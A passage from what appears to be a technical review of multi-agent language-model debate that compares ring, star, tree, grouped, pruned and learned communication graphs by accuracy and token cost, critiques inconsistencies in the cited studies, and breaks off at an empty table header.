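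The average hides larger differences between tasks. With Qwen, the sparse graph did 8 points better on arithmetic after two rounds of revision and 14 points better after three. On formal logic, it did 4 to 8 points worse with both models after two, three and five rounds. Eight points on this test is only ten questions, so the lower scores could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a ring preserves accuracy on every kind of problem.

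Choi and colleagues also report the formal-logic results inconsistently. A second table lists different scores for the same Qwen debates, and all six exactly match the Llama scores in the first table, which looks like a copying error. The sparse graph scores lower in both versions, but the result may rest on fewer separate measurements than it appears to.

Choi and colleagues also gave the five Qwen agents different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. On GSM8K, these agents scored 89.0% on the sparse graph and 80.3% on the fully connected graph. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A majority vote before any debate scored 93.7%, so debate lowered accuracy on both graphs, but less on the sparse one. The same pattern appears in Qwen's arithmetic results, where the vote before debate scored 99.0%.

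With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the sparse graph scored 84.3% on GSM8K after two rounds of revision, while the denser graph scored 94.0%. After a third round, both scored 93.7%. Slow communication does not easily explain the gap, since an answer can cross a ring of five agents in two revisions. Another possibility is that the scoring program failed to read some correct answers because of their format. That would help explain why a single agent of this model scored only 76%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 87%.

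*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a comparison with more agents and lower densities. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each read two, four or all nine of their peers (densities of 2/9, 4/9 and 1), with a new random selection in every round. Over three runs, accuracy in round 3 ranged from 56.7% to 59.7% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, and from 59.7% to 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. Reading two peers instead of nine cut prompt tokens on MMLU-Hard by 55%, from 17,401 to 7,854.

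In that experiment, agents that reviewed their own answers without reading any peers' answers scored higher than agents did at any density, with 61.0% on GSM-Hard and 66.7% on MMLU-Hard. On MMLU-Hard they also used fewer prompt tokens, at 6,170. The similar scores of the graphs therefore do not mean that any of them was a good choice.

The third paper, *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared a fully connected graph, a ring, a small-world graph and random links that changed every round, using eight copies of GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, ScienceQA and GSM8K. It reports that random links gave the highest accuracy and the lowest token cost on several tasks, and that the small-world graph came close to the best accuracy. The results appear in a chart, and the accompanying description gives neither exact scores nor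 the number of questions, so they add little evidence on how large a loss is possible.

The same group's later experiments include no fully connected graph, so they cannot test the original finding, but they show how much scores vary when the graph stays the same. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran debates among eight agents on a ring with several random seeds (starting values for the model's random choices). GPT-4o-mini averaged 90.7% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, which is larger than most of the differences between graphs in Li and colleagues' earlier tests.

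With the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the ring scored 98.0% on GSM8K. Repeating the 2024 test with this model would reveal little about density, because no other graph could score more than two points higher. With the same model, the ring scored 54.0% on GPQA-Diamond, which leaves room for a difference in either direction.

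## How do rings, stars, trees and groups compare?

When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated as a fully connected group, a star, a one-way ring and a tree, average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks differed by only 0.3 points between arrangements. Other comparisons show larger differences, but the rules for stopping, summarising or merging answers often change in them along with the links between models.

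### Four forms in one framework

*Exchange-of-Thought* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes its four forms of communication from computer network layouts. In "Memory", every agent writes to a shared log that all agents read, which makes the graph fully connected. "Report" is a star, and "Relay" is a one-way ring. "Debate" is a tree in which two sibling agents read each other and a parent agent reads both. Nothing travels back down the tree, so the agents at the bottom never see their parent's answer or anything from another branch. *AnyMAC* (2025), which proposes choosing the next agent step by step instead of fixing a graph, describes this missing information as a common weakness of trees.

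Yin and colleagues measure communication by the number of answers that agents receive in a round, counting each agent's own previous answer as one.

| Form | Answers received per round | 3 agents | 7 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (shared log) | n² | 9 | 49 | 225 |
| Star | 3n − 2 | 7 | 19 | 43 |
| One-way ring | 2n | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Tree | 7(n − 1)/2 | 7 | 21 | 49 |

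The star's total consists of the n agents' own answers, n − 1 answers that the hub reads and n − 1 copies of the hub's answer. The tree's formula counts seven answers for each family of a parent and its two children. In a tree with more than two levels, this counts the middle agents' own answers twice, once as children and once as parents. If each is counted once, the tree needs 3n − 2 answers, the same as the star.

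The one-way ring needs the fewest answers but spreads them the slowest. With n agents, an answer takes an average of n/2 steps to get from one agent to another in the ring, compared with 2 − 2/n in the star. For 15 agents, that is 7.5 steps in the ring and fewer than two in the star.

The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, each playing a different high-school student, and averaged five runs over the full test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a vote among three independent answers for comparison.

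| Benchmark | Questions | Fully connected | Star | One-way ring | Tree | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| MultiArith | 600 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| SingleEQ | 508 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| AddSub | 395 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| AQuA | 254 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 82.0 |
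| Average | | 87.2 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 84.3 |

The differences between the four forms are too small to support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that different forms suit different tasks, which they base on each form doing best on at least one benchmark. The largest difference is 1.5 points, or about four questions, on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The standard deviations between runs on AQuA are 1.2 to 2.8 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the four forms beat a single answer by 8.1 to 8.7 points.

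The experiment was very unlikely to reveal a large effect, because with three agents even the one-way ring delivers every answer to every agent within two steps. The debate also ended immediately if all three agents agreed in round 1, so the four forms worked identically on those questions.

### The stopping rule mattered more than the graph

In the main experiments, three agents debated until they all agreed, for at most five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority answer was used. Yin and colleagues also tried stopping as soon as any agent repeated its previous answer, and taking that answer as final.

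On AQuA, waiting for agreement raised accuracy by 4.3 points for the fully connected graph, 4.0 for the star, 7.6 for the one-way ring and 5.0 for the tree. If these gains refer to the scores in the table, the ring had the highest accuracy of the four when debates waited for agreement and the lowest, about 63%, under the other rule. This is probably because an agent on the one-way ring has read only one peer by round 2, so if the debate ends there, it has not read the third agent's answer.

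Agents also saw a confidence score with each peer answer, equal to the share of rounds in which the peer gave its most frequent answer. An agent that wrote 7, 9 and 7 has a confidence of 2/3. The prompt includes a warning that a score below 0.5 suggests a wrong solution. The earliest a score can fall that low is after round 3, if the peer has given three different answers, so no agent can see one before round 4. On SVAMP, most debates ended within three rounds. Adding the score raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 2.9 points across the four forms, but the warning can explain little of that gain if debates on GSM8K were similarly short.

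Early stopping also kept costs down. Yin and colleagues found that their debates on GSM8K cost 20% less than a vote among five independent answers, counting the price of both input and output tokens. The choice of form could save little more. In each round, the three agents together read six peer answers in the fully connected graph, four in the star or tree and three in the one-way ring, but their prompts also contained worked examples (eight for GSM8K).

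The same forms gave similar results in a later framework with a wider range of tasks, from translation and summarising to questions about ethics. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) found that forms which restrict what agents can read performed about as well as full access but took longer to converge, so he often prefers full access to save computation. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), which uses the same framework, cites this work as evidence that the form of discussion has little effect on performance.

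### The star's advantages and costs

A star's diameter stays at two however large the group, while a ring's grows with the number of agents.

But the hub's prompt also grows with the group. If the question is 150 tokens long and each answer is 100, the hub in a group of twenty reads 2,050 tokens per round, while each of the other agents reads 250. If each agent also shares 2,000 tokens of reasoning with its answer, the hub must read about 40,000. It then needs as large a context window as an agent in a fully connected graph, and the other agents have to wait for it at the end of each round.

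A hub may also write more than its peers. Becker found that agents with a central role and full access to information wrote longer texts on tasks such as summarising, but not on multiple-choice questions. He warns that long contributions can dominate a discussion.

The other drawback is that the group depends on the hub's judgement. In the example with Mara's pens, the right answer is 7 and agents 1 and 2 begin with 9. Suppose agent 1 is the hub and adopts the most common answer it sees, while the others copy the hub.

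| Round | Hub | The other five agents | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, by four to two |
| 2 | 7 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9, by five to one |
| 3 | 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, by five to one |

In round 2, the hub adopts its peers' correct answer while they adopt its old wrong one. The two sides then keep swapping answers, so whether the vote is right depends on when the debate stops. If the other agents keep their own answers when they disagree with the hub, the vote stays at 7. A designer could also let the hub revise first and show its new answer to the others in the same round.

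Real agents weigh the reasoning they read, so they will rarely behave this mechanically. But the more they defer to the hub, the more the group's accuracy depends on that one agent, so the best model is a natural choice for the hub.

Li and colleagues tested this idea with one GPT-3.5 agent and five Mistral 7B agents. The task was harmlessness labelling, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning benchmarks. The star scored 67.0% with GPT-3.5 as the hub and 65.8% with GPT-3.5 at the edge. Self-consistency with the same six agents scored 64.0%.

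Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that information takes. When GPT-3.5 is at the hub, its first answer reaches all five weaker agents in round 2. When it is at the edge, its first answer reaches the Mistral hub in round 2 and the remaining agents only in round 3, after the hub has rewritten it.

The scores are averages over the rounds of the debate, so a group that reaches the same final accuracy one round earlier gets a higher score. Part of the 1.2-point difference may therefore reflect speed. The difference is also small for a test with only 100 examples.

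A star of mixed models may not be worth building if the stronger model performs about as well alone. In Li and colleagues' tests with a single model, GPT-3.5 scored 66.0% on harmlessness with one answer and 67.0% with a vote among six, about the same as the mixed star with GPT-3.5 as its hub. Which model is stronger depends on the task. When the agents judged helpfulness, a single Mistral answer scored 60.8% and a single GPT-3.5 answer 56.5%, so GPT-3.5 might have been the wrong choice of hub for that task.

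Yin and colleagues found a similar effect in groups of three on GSM8K, a reasoning benchmark. The star scored just over one point higher with GPT-4 as the hub than with GPT-4 at the edge. In the tree, accuracy was 0.9 points higher with GPT-4 as the parent than as a child. Its position made almost no difference in the one-way ring or the fully connected graph, where no agent is more central than another. These tests used at most 1,000 questions, so differences of about a point could be chance, but they are in the same direction as Li and colleagues' result.

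### Debating in groups

A group debate links small, fully connected groups through summaries, which avoids a single hub. *GroupDebate* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agents into groups at random, and each group debates for a few rounds, usually two. The software then merges each group's answers into a summary and puts it in a shared pool. All agents read the summaries at the start of the next stage, then debate within their groups again. At the end, all the agents vote.

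When six agents debate for four rounds in two groups of three, each agent reads its two groupmates' responses in round 2, two summaries in round 3 and its groupmates' responses again in round 4. That makes six texts, the same as on a two-way ring, compared with fifteen on the fully connected graph. Information from each agent can reach all the others by round 3, one round earlier than on the ring. However, a model has to write the summaries, which may leave out a correct answer that only one agent gave.

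Liu and colleagues estimate the total number of tokens, input plus output, as growing in proportion to

MTQ + (M²T/N + MSN)C,

where M is the number of agents, N the number of groups, T the number of rounds, S the number of stages, Q the length of the question and C the maximum length of an answer or summary. The first term covers the question, which every agent reads in every round. M²T/N covers the answers within groups and shrinks as the groups get smaller. MSN covers the summaries and grows with the number of groups. The sum of these last two is smallest when they are equal, at N = √(MT/S). For six agents, four rounds and two stages, that is about 3.5 groups.

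They compared grouped and fully connected debates, each with five agents and three rounds, using five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller model trained on R1's output. The table shows how much grouping changed accuracy, in percentage points, and how much it reduced input plus output tokens.

| Benchmark | Average change in accuracy | Range across models | Tokens saved |
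|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.3 | +0.6 to +6.1 | 31–59% |
| Arithmetic | +1.3 | 0 to +5.2 | 19–77% |
| GPQA | +0.7 | −1.7 to +3.0 | 14–51% |
| MATH | +0.5 | −1.2 to +2.0 | 17–45% |
| GSM8K | −0.3 | −1.2 to +0.6 | 25–58% |

Grouping saved tokens in all 25 comparisons and raised accuracy in 16, with four ties. The largest gain in accuracy, on MMLU with GPT-3.5, reflects the weakness of the fully connected debate as much as the strength of the groups. The fully connected debate scored 68.8%, below the 70.2% of a single answer. The grouped debate scored 74.9%, and a vote among 40 independent answers scored 75.1%.

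Liu and colleagues' grouped debate differs from the standard debate in more than its links. When they calculate the cost of the standard debate, they assume that its agents keep earlier rounds in their prompts. Agents in the grouped debate keep only the latest answers or summaries. In a separate test, dropping the older material saved tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adding groups then saved more tokens and raised accuracy, but it also changed what agents read. Agents in the standard debate read summaries of their peers' answers, while agents in a group read their groupmates' answers in full. The higher accuracy could therefore come from reading complete reasoning as well as from having fewer links.

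The best group size is also unclear. With six GPT-3.5 agents and four rounds on MMLU, two groups of three scored 76.1% and used 20,300 tokens, while three groups of two scored 74.7% and used 18,600. The standard debate scored 68.8% and used 36,000. In *GroupDebate* (2024), the earlier version of the paper, smaller groups were more accurate and used fewer tokens, and four pairs beat two groups of four by 17%.

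The 2024 version reports token savings of up to 45.0% on arithmetic, 42.6% on GSM8K, 50.6% on MMLU and 51.7% on MATH, and accuracy gains of up to 25% on MMLU. The 2026 version reports an accuracy gain of up to 21.9% on GPQA in its introduction but only 1.2% in its results section. The token savings are therefore better established than any large gain in accuracy.

Dividing agents into groups can also make a debate possible when full connection fails. With six agents on MATH, the standard debate produced no result because its prompts exceeded GPT-3.5's context limit.

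### Passing on a single draft

The choice of graph appears to matter much more in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), which introduces MacNet. On MMLU, MacNet's accuracy ranged from 27.8% to 68.8% depending on the graph. But MacNet differs from a usual debate. Its links run one way and never form a loop. Along each link, a "critic" agent gives instructions and the next agent refines a draft. Only the refined draft moves on, and where several links meet, an agent merges the incoming drafts. The last agent's draft is the result, without a vote.

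The tests used GPT-3.5 and about four positions per graph. The table gives scores out of 100 on MMLU, short programming tasks (HumanEval), building software from a description (SRDD) and writing text from given concepts (CommonGen-Hard). The layered graph arranges agents in successive layers, and the random graph is a fully connected graph with some links removed.

| Graph | MMLU | HumanEval | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
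|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| Tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| Fully connected | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| Layered | 27.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Random | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The MacNet researchers conclude that denser graphs do better on average, up to a point. Their table supports this only weakly, because the tree scores slightly below the chain and the layered graph scores lowest of all. Denser graphs in MacNet also involve more work, because every link has its own critic and refinements. Four positions in a chain need seven agents, while four fully connected positions need ten. In an ordinary debate, adding a link gives an agent more to read but adds no agents or revisions.

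Merging drafts seems to explain some of the performance differences between graph shapes. When the researchers reversed the links, graphs that branch out did substantially better than graphs that merge many drafts. They attribute the star's advantage over the deeper tree to passing on only the latest draft, which can lose the contributions of distant agents. Neither effect necessarily arises in a debate where every agent keeps its own answer and votes.

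GPT-3.5 scored 35.4% on MMLU with a single answer per question in these tests, but 70.2% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but such a large gap suggests that prompts or scoring also played a part, and these could affect some graphs more than others. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate and warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when papers don't report them.

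The random graph had the highest average and took 52% less time than the fully connected one. The researchers suggest that its irregular links act as shortcuts between distant agents, but with about four positions, no agent is very far from another.

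## Do pruned or learned graphs beat simple ones, and do shorter debates save more?

Methods that choose links by a learned score or a rule have not clearly beaten linking every agent to two random peers. Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing links in 14-round debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, and average accuracy ranged only from 75.7% to 77.1%. Stopping after round 3 gave 77.3% accuracy and cut total input and output tokens by 78%. The researchers who developed the selection methods report larger gains, but most of their tests either used agents that differed from one another or changed other things besides the links.

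### Learning which links to keep

A designer can search for a good sparse graph before the models debate the real questions. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cut the Crap* with a four-step method called AgentPrune.

1. The software starts from a given graph, such as the fully connected one, and gives every link a score.
2. It draws several graphs at random, including high-scoring links more often, and has the agents answer a training question on each graph.
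3. It raises the scores of links that appear in successful graphs. A second term in the calculation favours scores that follow a few simple patterns, to filter out noise.
4. After 5 to 20 training questions, it deletes the lowest-scoring 30% or 50% of the links in one go ("one-shot pruning"). The remaining graph then stays the same for all later questions.

AgentPrune can handle links between rounds and links within a round, where agents write in turn and later agents read what earlier ones wrote. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of link in their main tests, with five GPT-4 agents in different roles.

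They tested on MMLU, GSM8K, three other math benchmarks and the programming benchmark HumanEval. The version that began with a fully connected graph averaged 89.7%, against 87.0% for a standard fully connected debate. On GSM8K it scored 95.6%, against 90.2%. But the standard debate had no links within a round, and the comparison doesn't include an unpruned graph with links both within and between rounds. The higher accuracy could therefore come from the additional links instead of the pruning.

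The comparison also lacks a graph with the same share of links deleted at random. An earlier test in the same paper suggests that this would have been a strong baseline. With four GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU, deleting 10% to 30% of the links at random raised accuracy by up to 2.8%. A ring would have been another natural baseline, because it needs no training and links five agents with ten one-way links, the same number left after deleting half of the full 20.

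Zhang and colleagues measured token savings by adding AgentPrune to AutoGen and GPTSwarm, two existing frameworks for teams of language model agents. They report that input tokens fell by 28.1% to 72.8%, while accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.8 points. On MMLU with AutoGen, input tokens fell by 28%, total tokens by 24%, and cost by 19%. GPTSwarm spends tokens searching for a good graph, so part of its larger saving may come from shortening that search. On GSM8K, the reported savings don't match the token counts printed beside them. The counts give 12% instead of 40% with AutoGen, and 75% instead of 61% with GPTSwarm.

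Training uses tokens too. If the software tries ten graphs on each of 20 training questions, it runs 200 debates. If the pruned graph then saves 36% of the tokens in each debate, as the ring did in the six-agent example, the savings match the tokens used in training after about 560 further questions.

### Dropping repeated answers

The method in *S2-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. During the debate, it removes peer answers that give an agent no new information.

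After round 1, the software extracts each agent's final answer. Before an agent revises, the software discards every peer answer that matches the agent's own or one it is already set to read. If nothing remains, the agent keeps its answer and skips the round, which uses no tokens. The agents debate in small groups that exchange summaries, as in Liu and colleagues' design, and the same filter applies to the summaries. The debate ends early if all the summaries agree.

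In the question about Mara's pens, agents 1 and 2 wrote 9 and the other four wrote 7. On a fully connected graph, each agent would read five peer answers, for a total of 30. With the filter but no groups, each reads one, because the others gave only one answer that differs from its own, and the total is 6. But agent 1 no longer knows that four peers wrote 7, so it has to judge the reasoning without knowing which answer is more common.

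Zeng and colleagues compared this method with three others, using five agents and four rounds. The table averages their results on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, GPQA and arithmetic. The GPT-4 averages leave out arithmetic because GPT-4 already scored 100% on it. Token counts are totals per question, in thousands.

| Method | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Tokens | GPT-4 accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Tokens |
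|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 67.2 | 31.1 | 80.6 | 73.2 | 66.8 | 72.0 |
| Neighbours only | 68.4 | 25.2 | 81.1 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Groups | 69.3 | 22.9 | 80.4 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 40.3 |
| S²-MAD | 69.1 | 9.3 | 80.1 | 11.4 | 66.5 | 14.2 |

S²-MAD used the fewest tokens in every comparison, 51% to 94% fewer than the fully connected debate. Its average accuracy was about the same as that of the simpler graphs. Zeng and colleagues reported an accuracy loss below 2.0%, but GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.8% to 88.1%. In a further test with eight GPT-3.5 agents on GSM8K, S²-MAD scored 83.4% to 85.1%, depending on how the agents were grouped, while the fully connected debate scored 86.7%.

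Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, again with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

| Version | Accuracy | Total tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Full S²-MAD | 85.6 | 4.7 |
| Without the filter | 87.6 | 13.4 |
| Without skipping rounds | 80.8 | 9.5 |
| Without early stopping | 84.4 | 5.0 |

The filter saved the most tokens but may have lowered accuracy by two points, perhaps because it hides how many agents support each answer. Early stopping saved few extra tokens, since agents that agree skip their turns anyway.

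A stricter filter did even better in one test. It compared whole responses instead of final answers, using cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are once a model has turned them into lists of numbers. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH and a similarity threshold of 0.40, accuracy was 74.5% with 4,200 total tokens, compared with 72.3% and 78,700 tokens for the fully connected debate. At such a low threshold, nearly every response counts as a repeat, so the agents probably hardly debated. Zeng and colleagues found that the best threshold differed between benchmarks, about 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH, which makes it hard to choose in advance.

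### Choosing the most useful peers

CortexDebate, from Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, ranks the peers an agent could read by how much they should help it. For each possible link, the software calculates a weight,

W = (C × R × I) / S.

- C estimates the peer model's general ability from its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training data.
- R is the peer's average confidence in its own answers so far, with very high and very low values trimmed.
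- I is the average difference between the two agents' answers so far, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity.
- S is the number of chances to debate that the peer has missed.

The agent then reads only the peers whose weight is at least the average weight of all the links leading to it. Suppose two peers both have C = 0.5 and S = 2. The first has a confidence of 0.8, but its answers differ from the agent's by only 0.1, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.02. The second has a confidence of 0.6 and a difference of 0.3, so its weight is 0.045. The average is 0.0325, so the agent reads only the second peer. The formula can therefore give a less confident peer more weight than a confident one whose answers are closer to the agent's.

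In the formula, C hardly distinguishes between models of similar size. A model with 7 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens gets about 0.51, as does one with 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. S is zero in the first revision, when no agent has missed anything, so the software needs an additional rule to avoid dividing by zero.

Sun and colleagues used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5, Mistral, Typhoon-1.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. They tested them on eight benchmarks with 100 questions each, then repeated four of the benchmarks with a stated 1,000 questions each, which can't be right for GPQA because it has only 448. The table shows results from the larger tests. LongBench measures understanding of long texts, and its score is an average over several tasks. The savings count only the input to each agent.

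| Benchmark | Fully connected | Neighbours only | CortexDebate | Input saved vs fully connected | Input saved vs neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.2 | 49.5 | 56.3 | 48% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.4 | 49.1 | 58.9 | 47% | 10% |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 32.8 | 36.6 | 49% | 18% |
| LongBench | 46.3 | 54.1 | 59.6 | 45% | 19% |

Sun and colleagues highlight a maximum token saving of 70.79%, but this is relative to a method in which agents review one another's answers. That method uses more tokens than a standard debate, so the saving over a standard debate is smaller.

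The advantages of 6.8 and 9.8 points over the neighbour graph on MATH and MMLU-Pro are too large to be explained by the choice of questions, and they are the best evidence that careful selection can help. A test of the method's parts supports this, with the full method averaging 69.4% over the eight smaller benchmarks and a sparse graph without the formula averaging 62.7%. Choosing peers by their stated confidence alone scored 62.1%, no better than the sparse graph without the formula.

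The exact rule for cutting links has weaker support. On 100 MATH questions, agents scored 57% when they read only peers above the average weight, 52% when they read only those above the median, and 56% when they excluded the three lowest-ranked peers. Each agent has only four possible peers, so the median rule left two and the last rule left one. Such similar rules are unlikely to truly differ by five points, with one peer nearly the best choice and two the worst.

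In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) propose DySCo, which adds up similar signals instead of multiplying them. Each agent reads messages from the two peers with the highest combined score for past reliability, confidence, disagreement and relevance, minus a penalty for long messages.

With six GPT-3.5 agents and 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, DySCo averaged 82.7%. The fully connected debate averaged 80.8%, two random peers 78.9% and a ring 78.8%. DySCo used 4,400 total tokens per question, 69% fewer than the fully connected debate but slightly more than the ring. Besides using different links from the ring, DySCo has each sender write a critique of at most 120 words for the particular receiver, and it gives trusted agents more weight in the final vote. A version that chose peers only by past reliability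 averaged 80.2%, 1.2 points more than random peers, a difference that could be due to chance.

The token counts are also puzzling. On GSM8K, six independent answers used 2,500 tokens. A second round with answers of the same length would bring the total to about 5,000, even if no model read a peer's answer. Yet Gou and Liu report 4,200 for a ring with up to three rounds of revision. A total that low would require much shorter revised answers or many debates that ended without revision.

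In *PEAR*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep the shape of a sparse graph but reassign agents to its positions each round. Their method favours arrangements where confident agents criticise unsure ones that disagree with them. It avoids giving more readers to agents that have already persuaded many others, whereas CortexDebate gives higher weights to agents that have debated often. Across six models and four benchmarks, they report gains of up to 9.0 points over the strongest competing method.

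Using fewer links does not necessarily save tokens. PEAR, like DySCo, needs a separate critique for each link. With six agents and two peers each, the agents write 12 critiques and 6 revised answers per round, while an ordinary debate needs only the 6 answers.

Feng and colleagues also prove that PEAR treats all agents alike, so renaming them would not change the results on average. Drawing peers at random has the same property, so the proof does not show that PEAR should be more accurate.

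### Two random peers against more elaborate rules

In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang and colleagues had every agent read exactly two peers in each revision under every method. This separates the effect of which peers an agent reads from the effect of how many it reads. All eight agents were copies of GPT-4o-mini, and each debate ran for 14 rounds unless a stopping rule ended it sooner.

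On the small-world graph, each agent kept one neighbour and drew a new distant peer every round. With random peers, each agent drew two different peers every round, possibly including some it had read before. The learned graph was adapted from AgentPrune and trained on separate questions. Another rule switched between the ring, the small-world graph and random peers depending on how much the agents disagreed. The table gives accuracy in percent and total tokens (input plus output) per question. The ScienceQA results cover only questions without pictures.

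| Choice of peers | ARC-Challenge | ScienceQA | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 90.7 | 96.0 | 90.7 | 63.3 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 57,300 |
| Small-world | 90.7 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 64.7 | 42.0 | 77.1 | 57,500 |
| Two random peers | 91.3 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 65.3 | 42.0 | 76.9 | 57,400 |
| AgentPrune-style | 91.3 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 76.3 | 57,600 |
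| Switching by disagreement | 90.7 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 64.0 | 40.7 | 76.5 | 57,300 |
| Two random peers, stopped at round 3 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 65.3 | 43.3 | 77.3 | 12,400 |

Two simpler switching methods, one with a fixed schedule and one random, averaged 75.7% and 75.9%. The token counts for full debates are nearly identical because every agent reads two answers in each revision.

The differences in average accuracy are too small to rank the methods. Wang and colleagues state that they ran each test five times, but the means and standard deviations on every benchmark except ScienceQA fit three runs of 50 questions instead. For example, three scores of 88%, 90% and 94% would give the ring's mean of 90.7% and standard deviation of 3.1 on GSM8K. If each test was three runs of 50 questions, the ring and the random peers differ by two answers out of 150 on GPQA-Diamond.

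A repeated measurement confirms that the scores are noisy. Random peers stopped at round 3 score 43.3% on GPQA-Diamond in the main table and 48.7% in a second table. The first figure comes from separate short debates and the second from full debates cut off at round 3, but the procedure is the same up to that point. This 5.3-point gap is more than three times the difference between the best and worst averages in the experiment.

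The experiment tested only one number of peers and did not include a fully connected debate, so it also doesn't show how many links the designer of a sparse debate should use.

### Why the results conflict

The results may conflict partly because Wang and colleagues used identical agents. When all the agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, no agent is better than another before the question arrives. A graph learned in advance can then have a better shape, but it can't be based on which agents are worth reading. Limiting each agent to two peers also restricts the possible shapes.

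The original AgentPrune used agents with different roles and could give some of them more readers than others. Wang and colleagues' version kept the degree fixed and used only links between rounds, so its result is weak evidence against the full method.

The five agents in CortexDebate were different models, so choosing which agents read each other had even more potential to help. If some models are better at certain questions, an agent can gain by reading only those. This may be why Sun and colleagues found a clear advantage over a plain sparse graph. They did not repeat the test with identical agents, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

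Identical agents also become different once they have answered. Selection methods that look at the current answers, such as S²-MAD, DySCo and PEAR, can use this difference, but Wang and colleagues did not test these methods. Their switching rule used the group's overall disagreement to choose a type of graph, but did not use what each agent had written to choose peers within that type.

Learned links might also help when some agents are deliberately unreliable, since a rule that picks peers at random cannot avoid them. When Zhang and colleagues altered agents' role descriptions to mislead the group, accuracy on MMLU dropped from 83.1% to 78.4% in a fully connected graph, but only from 84.7% to 83.9% with AgentPrune.

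Wang and colleagues conclude only that researchers should compare complex methods with randomly chosen peers before claiming the complexity is worthwhile. Their evidence supports this, especially since Zhang and colleagues did not include random pruning in their main comparison. A fair test would also have to keep the messages and the vote the same, which Gou and Liu did not do.

### Stopping early

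Stopping at round 3 allows two revisions. In Wang and colleagues' main test, it reduced total tokens from 57,400 to 12,400, almost exactly in proportion to the number of rounds. When they cut full debates off at different points, average accuracy was close to its peak in rounds 2 to 5, and they could not distinguish round 3 from rounds 2, 4 or 5. Stopping at round 3 is therefore reasonable, but stopping at round 2 might be just as accurate and use fewer tokens.

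They also tried two rules that stop the debate at a different round for each question. The simpler rule stops it once the majority answer has stayed the same for two successive revisions. The other also requires a low uncertainty score, which is the average of the spread of answers and the share of agents that just changed their answer. If six of eight agents answer 7, two answer 9, and one of the eight has just switched, the score is 0.20, below the limit of 1/3.

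Because both rules need two stable revisions, neither can stop before round 3. They can only add rounds to the fixed cutoff.

| Stopping rule, with two random peers | Average accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop at round 3 | 77.3 | 12,400 |
| Stable majority | 76.1 | 13,800 |
| Stable majority and low uncertainty | 77.2 | 18,600 |

The extra rounds went mostly to hard questions but improved accuracy little. On GPQA-Diamond, the rule with the uncertainty score reached 44.0% accuracy with 38,300 tokens, equivalent to about six rounds. The fixed cutoff reached 43.3% with 19,200 tokens, a difference of one correct answer if the test had 150 questions. Combining the uncertainty rule with switching between graphs did not help either; it averaged 76.8% accuracy and used 18,800 tokens.

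Either rule can also stop a debate in which the agents have settled early on a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with other models on three benchmarks to see whether short debates still work. The table shows accuracy with random peers at round 14 and at round 3 of the same debates. The last column gives the range of total token savings across the benchmarks.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens saved |
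|---|---|---|---|---|
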